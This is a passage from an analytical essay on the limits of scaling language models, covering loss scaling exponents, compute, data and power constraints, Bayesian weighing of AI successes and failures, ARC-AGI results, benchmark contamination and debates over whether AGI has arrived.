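The target, a tenfold reduction in loss, is a bigger problem. On the Chinchilla fit, no amount of scaling could achieve it, because 87% of the loss is a floor that human readers face too. The calculation also holds the method fixed. If algorithmic progress brought a threefold gain each year, it would cover a factor of 10²⁰ in 42 years; a sixfold gain would cover it in 26. These estimates are unreliable because they assume that the trend will last through twenty factors of ten, but the size of the factor alone does not settle whether it can be reached.

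In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) answer critics who attribute the small exponents to leaving out the loss floor. They accept that the exponent may be about 1/3 when the floor is included, but argue that the floor makes up most of the loss in large models, so the total still falls very slowly. If the exponent is 1/3 and the floor is a tenth of the starting loss, a millionfold increase in scale reduces the loss to 0.1 + 0.9/100, or 0.109 of its starting value. Another thousandfold increase reduces it only to 0.1009, a further fall of about 7%.

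The arithmetic is right, but that last increase removed nine-tenths of the avoidable error. Total error hardly changes because almost all of what remains is unavoidable. A slow fall in total error may therefore mean that the model already predicts nearly as well as possible.

To explain the small exponents, Succi and colleagues also cite a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in which α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. Halving the spacing between points in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, so a model of high-dimensional data needs far more parameters to become slightly more precise. If d is about 100 for language, α is 0.04. They conclude that any data with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. Yet they describe 4/d as a lower bound, so the true exponent could still be above 0.1.

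### How long algorithmic progress can pay

Kaplan reported in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation have usually been too high. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, also took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

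A critic who overestimates the computation used today will also overestimate the computation needed later. Kaplan's account also weakens the assumption that each advance must require many times more computation than the last. But algorithmic progress is not scaling, so these models are poor evidence that scaling alone would have been enough. They fit the view that researchers still have to find better methods, and suggest that researchers have been finding them quickly. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

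The estimate for fixed hardware may be too optimistic. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computation at about 10¹⁵ operations and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer gives about 91-fold. Some of the apparent improvement in methods therefore depends on using more computation. If developers stopped buying chips, g would probably fall below the rates measured while computation was growing.

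Estimates of g also depend on what researchers count as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard just to keep ever larger collections of chips busy. If they succeed, the chips do the same share of useful work as before, and the measured algorithmic progress is zero, even though the larger run would have failed without this work. Such work seems to matter less at small scale. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found that nearly all the gains in public contests to train a small model as fast as possible came from needing fewer operations.

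Developers keep buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that makes effective compute grow 7.8-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow a millionfold in under seven years, provided the largest training runs grow as fast as total capacity.

### The electricity for reinforcement learning

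In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate the cost of continuing to scale reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, giving a model about 100 times as long to reason raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the computation, which is 100 squared.

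Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more thinking improves a model about as much as 100 times more pretraining, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. By the same squaring rule, achieving that step with reinforcement learning would take 1,000², or a million, times the computation.

The early increases in reinforcement learning required relatively little extra computation because it began as a tiny part of training. If it uses 0.01% of the computation, multiplying it by 10,000 only doubles the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by another 10,000 makes the total 5,000 times larger. If it already uses 100 gigawatt-hours, a millionfold increase would again need about three times the electricity the world generates in a year. Ord concluded that developers had already made most of the available gains. *METR Time Horizons*,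 a post on how long a task AI systems can complete, also predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computation.

Ord's estimate is a good argument against scaling up the same training method, but it rests on a few charts, one kind of test and the training methods of 2024 and early 2025. A method that learns more from each attempt would change the slope. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its index of capabilities in September 2026, compared with 149 for o3, and that gain did not take a million times the electricity. As with the Claude models, this is stronger evidence against the forecast of a slowdown than against the claim about scaling alone.

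### Text, chips and power

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a scaling law in which the scarcer of two resources, training data or model capacity, limits performance. An estimate that counts only the cost of computation can therefore miss the resource that is holding performance back.

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after allowing for quality and repetition. If datasets kept growing at the usual rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. More computation doesn't add to that stock, so there is an in-principle limit on how much it can improve a model that learns only from public text.

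Models may already have gained much of the benefit of the available text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the stock. On the Chinchilla fit, the part of the loss due to limited data is about 0.08 at that size and 0.04 with all 300 trillion tokens. Using the remaining text would therefore lower the loss by about 0.05 (before rounding), or less than 3%. Such small differences can matter, but the remaining text does not offer a large, easy improvement.

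The usual reply is that models can reread the same text a few times with nearly the same benefit, and can also learn from images, video and material that models generate. Coveney and Succi warn that training on generated text may make errors compound, though they think developers can avoid this. The danger is greatest when nothing checks the text. A program can run generated code or verify a generated proof before another model learns from it, but there is no comparable check for an essay about foreign policy.

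Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030. These are its central figures, and the ranges around them span a factor of ten or more.

| Constraint | Largest training run, in operations | Multiple of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 9,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 |
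| Delays in passing results between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 300,000 |

Power is the tightest constraint, allowing a 2,000-fold increase. A 100-fold increase would fit within that limit, but a millionfold increase would exceed it by a factor of 500. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, four years of it would cover a factor of 81, leaving a shortfall of about six. At sixfold a year, it would cover nearly 1,300, which is more than enough. A claim that a millionfold increase is out of reach by 2030 therefore depends on which rate is right. Even a 2,000-fold increase is far from certain. If the capacity of the world's chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be only 46 times larger by 2030, so a single run would have to use a much bigger share of it than now.

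Spending cannot grow at its present pace for long either. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is quadrupling every year. A company that spent $10 billion in one year and kept up that rate would spend about $10 trillion five years later, close to a tenth of the world's output.

### The prediction errors of 2026

OpenAI's figures on its own models, published in November 2026, show how much the calculation depends on the size of the goal. Pachocki gives the models' loss on unseen code from the company's own software, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

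Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these losses use natural logarithms rather than base-2 logarithms. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 reduces the loss by 9%. Even with the pessimistic exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that takes (0.76/0.69)²⁰, or about seven, times the computation. A critic who says that halving the loss takes a million times the computation may be right about the exponent but be assuming a larger reduction than anyone needs.

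The estimate of seven times the computation could be too low, because nobody knows the true floor for this code. If the floor were 0.60, the avoidable part would have to fall from 0.16 to 0.09, which would take about 46 times the computation at an exponent of 0.15. If it were 0.70, no amount of computation would reach 0.69.

The date is just as uncertain. Cotra and Denain, writing for the research organisation METR, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A further fall of 0.07 would take more than three years at the old rate but five months at the new one. The size of the speed-up depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times faster.

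The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the average since GPT-3.5, roughly 0.06 a year, is a better guide, and the next 0.07 would take a little over a year. Anthropic's figures partly support this. According to Techkoll, METR sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

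The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov checked 19 downloadable models for this effect and found that using web text or other material instead of code made little difference to his results.

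Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which is the graph needed to estimate cost. The existing graph plots them against release dates, but it still refutes the claim that pretraining had stopped improving.

Pretraining loss is weak evidence about general ability because the two have changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, although OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved since GPT-4. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that two broad indices of ability showed no matching acceleration.

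One possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesize, is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Improving at this would raise test scores without changing the pretraining loss, and the indices would combine these gains with those from lower pretraining loss.

A model's loss is evidence of its ability. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in capability scores, though scores also rose over time among models with the same loss. He also gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. Calculating the cost of reaching a lower loss therefore does not tell us what general intelligence would cost.

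### When a shortfall is final

Suppose a goal needs 1,000 times more computation than anyone can now obtain. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, they will close that gap in 6.3 years. Even without better algorithms, computing capacity growing 2.6-fold a year would close it in 7.2 years. A critic who calls the goal impossible because of this gap has shown at most that it will take a few years longer.

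A shortfall of 10⁶⁰ is a different matter. Added to a run of 10²⁶ operations, it means 10⁸⁶ operations. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's bound,

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly a billionth of what a present chip uses for one operation. Even if each operation erased only a single bit at that minimum, 10⁸⁶ of them would use all the energy that 2 × 10²¹ stars like the Sun radiate in their lifetimes. That is some ten billion galaxies of 200 billion Suns each. This is still a practical limit by definition, but for planning purposes it is as final as an in-principle one. The only escape that physics leaves open is reversible computing, which in theory avoids erasing bits, and nobody can build such a machine at anything like this scale.

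When the resources needed grow exponentially with the size of the goal, they quickly reach such numbers. In the control panel example, trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps. If each setting required erasing one bit at Landauer's bound, the Sun's lifetime energy output would be enough for about 215 switches. Steady progress does not help much, because making computers six times more efficient every year adds only about 2.6 switches a year.

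Scaling laws for language models are a less severe limit if the goal is a modest fall in loss. Each halving of the avoidable error multiplies the required compute by the same factor, so compute grows exponentially with the number of halvings. At an exponent of 0.05, one halving takes about 10⁶ times as much compute, and ten take about 10⁶⁰ times as much. At 0.15, ten halvings take about 10²⁰ times as much. Critics who rely on the exponent therefore need to say how many halvings general intelligence requires, and nobody has established that number.

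Extrapolating the rate of progress also becomes unreliable for factors this large. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress would amount to a factor of 10⁶⁰ in 77 years, but the measured trend spans little more than a decade.

A single new method can still remove a huge shortfall at once. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, yet AlphaGo beat the best human players by examining a tiny fraction of them. It did not solve Go, but winning did not require that. So a shortfall of 10⁶⁰ is a conclusive reason to give up scaling a particular method, but it does not rule out a different method or a goal that a good approximate answer would meet.

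## Weighing successes and failures as evidence

Few disputes about scaling end with a proof or an agreed cost estimate, so critics and optimists mostly argue from models' successes and failures. Many of these results fit a practical limit about as well as an in-principle one. A result helps distinguish the two only if it is more likely under one kind of limit than the other.

### How far one observation should move anyone

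Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the size of the shift:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | in-principle limit) / P(observation | no such limit)

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a particular system faces an in-principle limit on a particular task, and the system then tries the task and fails. Failure was certain if the limit exists and perhaps 80% likely if it doesn't, because the system may still be too small. The odds that the limit exists rise from 1 to 1.25, which is a probability of about 56%.

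| Observation | Chance if the limit exists | Chance if it does not | Probability of the limit, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| Error stays flat over four tenfold increases in scale | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| One genuine success | 0% | Anything above 0% | 0% |

Ten independent failures would raise the probability to 90%, but failures are rarely independent. A model that is too small will get ten similar questions wrong for the same reason, so the tenth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

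A flat error curve is stronger evidence because a practical limit normally goes with a slow fall in error. Even at the pessimistic exponent of 0.05, a 10,000-fold increase in computation should remove 37% of the avoidable error. The 10% in the table is the chance of a flat curve from other causes, such as a shortage of data. Someone who puts that chance at 40% should end at 69%, not 90%.

The choice of score can also hide progress. Suppose a task has 100 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. As the success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.003% to 0.6%, which looks flat on a linear scale. At 99% per step, it reaches 37%. Critics who rely on a flat line should therefore check a score that gives credit for partial progress.

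One genuine success refutes a claimed limit for that system and task, but an apparent success is weaker evidence because leaked answers could explain it. If a system with the limit would appear to succeed 5% of the time because of leaked answers, and a system without it would appear to succeed 50% of the time, an apparent success lowers the probability of the limit from 50% to 9%.

### Blunders, bets and forecasts

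In 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of blunders by GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. When the prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join, the model gave the total as seventeen. For the location of clothes dropped off at the dry cleaner's, it produced "my mom's house". Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in John Locke's idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience, and wrote that the experiment had so far failed.

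Scott Alexander replied in June 2022 on Astral Codex Ten that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, so scaling can explain much of the improvement. For those kinds of question, the earlier failures were evidence only that GPT-2 was too small. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also found new blunders in GPT-3. In one, it had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

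Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had risen, but argued that the underlying problem, the lack of a world model, remained. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing, so the bet could not have distinguished their views.

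Alexander made a different bet that year, with a reader, about image generators. He would win if, by June 2025, a program could correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, with ten tries at each. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander declared victory within months, withdrew the claim after readers objected, and declared victory again in 2025 based on GPT-4o's image generator. The result refutes the claim that neural networks could not put such scenes together. It is poor evidence about scaling, because GPT-4o's generator used a different method from that of DALL-E 2, whose mistakes had prompted the bet.

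Alexander also put Marcus's GPT-3 questions to a five-year-old, who scored only 73% to the model's 63%. He inferred that a system can reason badly without missing a part, since a child's brain has all the parts of an adult's. One child is a tiny sample, but a single counterexample is enough to show that absurd mistakes don't prove a system lacks the mechanism for reasoning.

Steven Pinker instead used the blunders to test whether people use language the way GPT-3 does, and he thought they don't. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. The blunders are good evidence on that question, but weaker evidence about what scaling can achieve because, as Pinker pointed out, an artificial system can match a natural one while working differently, just as aeroplanes fly differently from birds.

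Alexander's forecasts for 2030 were more cautious than his side's reputation would suggest. He gave a 97% chance that someone would release a deep-learning language model that Marcus admitted was significantly better than those of 2022, and a 66% chance that one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He set no date for AGI, but was 90% confident that it would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would do so without people deliberately adding the symbolic machinery that Marcus recommends, and only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift. Aaronson remarked that Alexander's and Marcus's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

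The first forecast has come true, since Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" in a March 2024 article. The second is hard to score because nobody agreed on the questions or the number of errors to allow. The 40% is the most revealing figure because it means the optimist thought AGI would more likely than not take a further new idea. Marcus said in the same article that AGI was possible but needed a paradigm shift, so the two differed in degree on whether the existing method was enough.

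In that article, Marcus graded his own 2022 essay and marked nearly every statement "still true" or pending. Many of the statements described things that had not happened yet, such as AI replacing a radiologist. Such a statement stays true until the event happens, and each year without the event is one more failure of the weak kind that moves even odds to 56%.

### Proofs that nobody could have copied

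A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 made the bolder prediction that GPT would be unable to answer any question people had not already answered. Aaronson had listed abilities to look for by the end of the decade as developers "further scaled and tweaked" language models. These abilities included representing the outside world, rejecting absurd premises, avoiding self-contradiction and "even" generating original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses.

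Four years later, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number to grow only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture by July. That conjecture is a long-standing problem about covering every link of a network exactly twice with closed loops.

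A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable, appeared the same month. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches volume at each point. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, another polynomial map can always reverse it. This is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

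A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

An open problem is an unusually clean test because a model cannot have memorised the answer. These results refute the reader's prediction and any claim that systems built on neural networks cannot produce original proofs. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will not handle sequences missing from their training text.

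However, which claims these results refute depends on the systems that produced them. Current models are not pure text predictors, and a mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together. The results therefore don't refute the narrower claim that a pure text predictor of any size would never have found these proofs. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from computation and how much from better methods.

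Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, discount the proofs that models have found for some of Erdős's problems. They cite Tao's view that the proofs mainly reflect rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and add that some of the problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. That caution was reasonable for minor problems, but obscurity cannot explain the Riemann hypothesis, which was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Human mathematicians also do a great deal of recombination, and a claim that a system will never prove a given theorem is wrong once the system proves it, whatever method it uses.

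Results on Aaronson's other items are mixed. There is now substantial evidence for models of the world, much of it from the ARC-AGI tests below. The record on rejecting bad premises is worse. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a comparison in which people judging news sources withheld judgement when evidence was sparse or conflicting, while language models tended to give confident verdicts, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

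### ARC-AGI, version by version

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover without instructions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost per task, because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence.

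A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as whether it succeeds. It gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people who are new to the game. The score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and stores its notes. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next.

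| Test and date | System | Score | How, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | Text prediction |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | A much larger training run |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Reinforcement learning and long reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3 | 87.5% | The same, with 172 times the computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Contest winner | 24.03% | Offline, on limited hardware |
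| ARC-AGI-2, December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | Offline, on limited hardware |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness, $26,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, $19,000 |
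| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter (70.3% with the Standard harness) |

The first three rows are the best evidence here for the critics. Four years of larger training runs raised the score from 0% to 5%, and then a new method raised it to 75.7% within the year. Anyone who said in 2023 that enlarging text predictors would not solve these puzzles at any affordable size was close to right. But the score did rise slightly, and computation grew by closer to a factor of 100 than 10,000, so these results don't establish an in-principle limit. With the new method, adding computation did improve the score, but it took 172 times as much to cut o3's errors by about half.

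Much of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 had little to do with the models. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by turning on two settings, one that retained its reasoning between moves and one that condensed long histories. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan its moves. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it.

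Their procedure reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat, and public games are easier to prepare for than hidden ones. Even so, a critic who took the 13.33% as the network's limit would have been wrong, because that score reflected the limits of its notebook. In the claim's terms, S had changed while the parameters, data and training had not, so this gain came from neither scaling nor better training.

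ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the later model, turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, more reasoning per move lowered the total cost from $48,000 at the medium setting to $26,000 at the maximum, because the model wasted fewer moves.

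This is awkward for both sides of the argument about symbols. Marcus can point out that success came through explicit rules, as he said it would. But he had expected that people would need to add the symbolic part, and no engineer built the rule system into Astra, which produced it as output from a trained network.

Small systems have also done surprisingly well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score on the private set. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program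 searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53%.

None of these three could write an essay or prove a theorem, so they are not evidence that scale is unnecessary for general ability. But they undermine the use of ARC-AGI scores as a measure of what scale has achieved. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reaches a similar conclusion about an entry near the top of the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It scored 87.22 in twelve hours on four modest chips, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. However, the entry started from an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit, so its score depended partly on scaling done by others.

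### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A high score is weak evidence if the answers were in the model's training data. Language models train on much of the public web, where test questions end up along with their solutions. Landgrebe and Smith cite experiments in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and some commercial models could still supply it, which is hard to explain unless the question was in their training data. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks.

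SWE-bench Verified shows how a test can understate or overstate a model's ability. Models try to fix real faults that users reported in public software projects, and each project's own tests determine whether the repair works. By early 2026 the best models scored nearly 80%. In February, as Landgrebe and Smith recount, OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting the score.

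Leaks inflate models' scores, while faulty tests lower them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems in a set of 500. If no correct repair could pass any of those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model's score of 95% would be suspicious. The real ceiling may be higher, since a flawed test may still accept some correct repairs. Even so, a plateau near 80% would not have been evidence of a limit on the models, because the faulty tests could have caused it.

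A later test, SWE-bench Pro, drew partly on private code that models could not have seen. At its release, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the difference.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. On Chatbot Arena, visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. Some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best. If ten versions were equally good and chance shifted each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 15 points above the versions' true level.

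Landgrebe and Smith believe AGI is impossible, but they rightly concede that compromised tests don't prove it, because a model may still have an ability that a test overstated. Discounting a bad test only moves the reader back toward their original estimate of the odds. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail tests with hidden, constantly renewed material that resists optimisation. The private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles met some of those conditions, and the winning score on them rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

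### Whether human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Their starting definition was a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They reasoned that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, they sorted the evidence into three tiers:

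- Turing-test level, meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- Expert level, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields.
- Superhuman level, meaning revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make either.

They held that leading models had reached the first two, and that demanding perfection would disqualify every human being.

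In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, several philosophers objected to the definition. Daniel Story noted that it refers to what humans can do, although the comment later dismisses bodily skills as an anthropocentric requirement. Kenny Easwaran noted that it assumes people have general intelligence, which Pinker would deny. Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues accept that present models don't do this unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even though it only answered questions. If Conner's condition belongs in the definition, a system that only responds to requests cannot in principle be generally intelligent, but this limit comes from the definition.

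Tim Maudlin raised the oldest objection, that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. This does not matter if the goal is defined by ability, since a table that could do every cognitive task would meet it. But it matters a good deal for prediction, because nobody can test every task, and any claim of general ability must extrapolate from tested tasks to untested ones. That extrapolation is safer for a human, whose abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways, than for a machine whose abilities may not.

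Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the same point with pigeons, which can learn to sort unfamiliar photographs by whether they show people, though nobody thinks they have the human concept of a person. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This argument is weaker, because slow adoption would produce the same figure however capable the models were.

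Even if Chen and colleagues are right, they have not shown that scaling alone can produce general intelligence, because the models they had in mind had learned through reinforcement as well as prediction. If they are wrong, the models' shortfall could reflect either a practical limit or an in-principle one.

### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw a less sweeping conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as transformative, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In a first trial of open-ended AI research, leading agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

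Most of the successes above are on verifiable tasks. People can check a proof, a game ends with a clear result, and even the research problems in TasteVal came with a score. Reinforcement learning needs such a signal, so it should help most where one exists, which is a plausible explanation for the gap. More computation does not create a reliable score for a research paper, and if skills learned from games and proofs did not carry over, no amount of that training would close the gap.

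Experiments can test whether training on games, code and other simulated domains transfers to domains where data is hard to collect. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra raised this possibility with Narayanan. He agreed that such generalisation was exactly what to watch for, so he has identified a result that would count against his own expectation.

A rejected batch of papers is one failure, or a few related ones, so it changes the odds only a little. A growing gap between scores on verifiable and open-ended tasks is not much more informative. If verifiable scores rise from 20% to 90% while open-ended scores rise from 10% to 40%, the gap grows from 10 points to 50 even though the open-ended score quadruples. A critic who suspects an in-principle limit needs to show that the open-ended score stays flat as systems grow. Kapoor and colleagues don't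 claim that it does, and they plan to repeat their trials as models improve.

### What should count against each claim

Optimists tend to ignore failures because the next model may succeed, while critics tend to ignore successes because the test was too easy. Both are sometimes justified, which makes it more important for them to say beforehand which results would change their minds.

| Claim | What its supporters should accept as evidence against it |
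|---|---|
| No amount of scaling will let a pure text predictor do a given task | One success by such a predictor on a version whose answer was not in its training text |
| No neural network will ever do the task | One success by any neural network, including one trained by a new method |
| Scaling will cost too much before a stated date | A success before that date at an affordable price, with the method unchanged |
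| Scaling the present method will be enough for AGI | Scores on new, varied tasks that stay flat over several tenfold increases, with enough data and a sound test, or that rise only when the method changes |
| AGI has already arrived | Repeated failure at ordinary mental work that most people can learn, given the same tools, time and instructions |
| Open-ended work will lag far behind verifiable work | Experts who do not know the source accepting AI research as often as human research, from systems that trained mainly on verifiable tasks |
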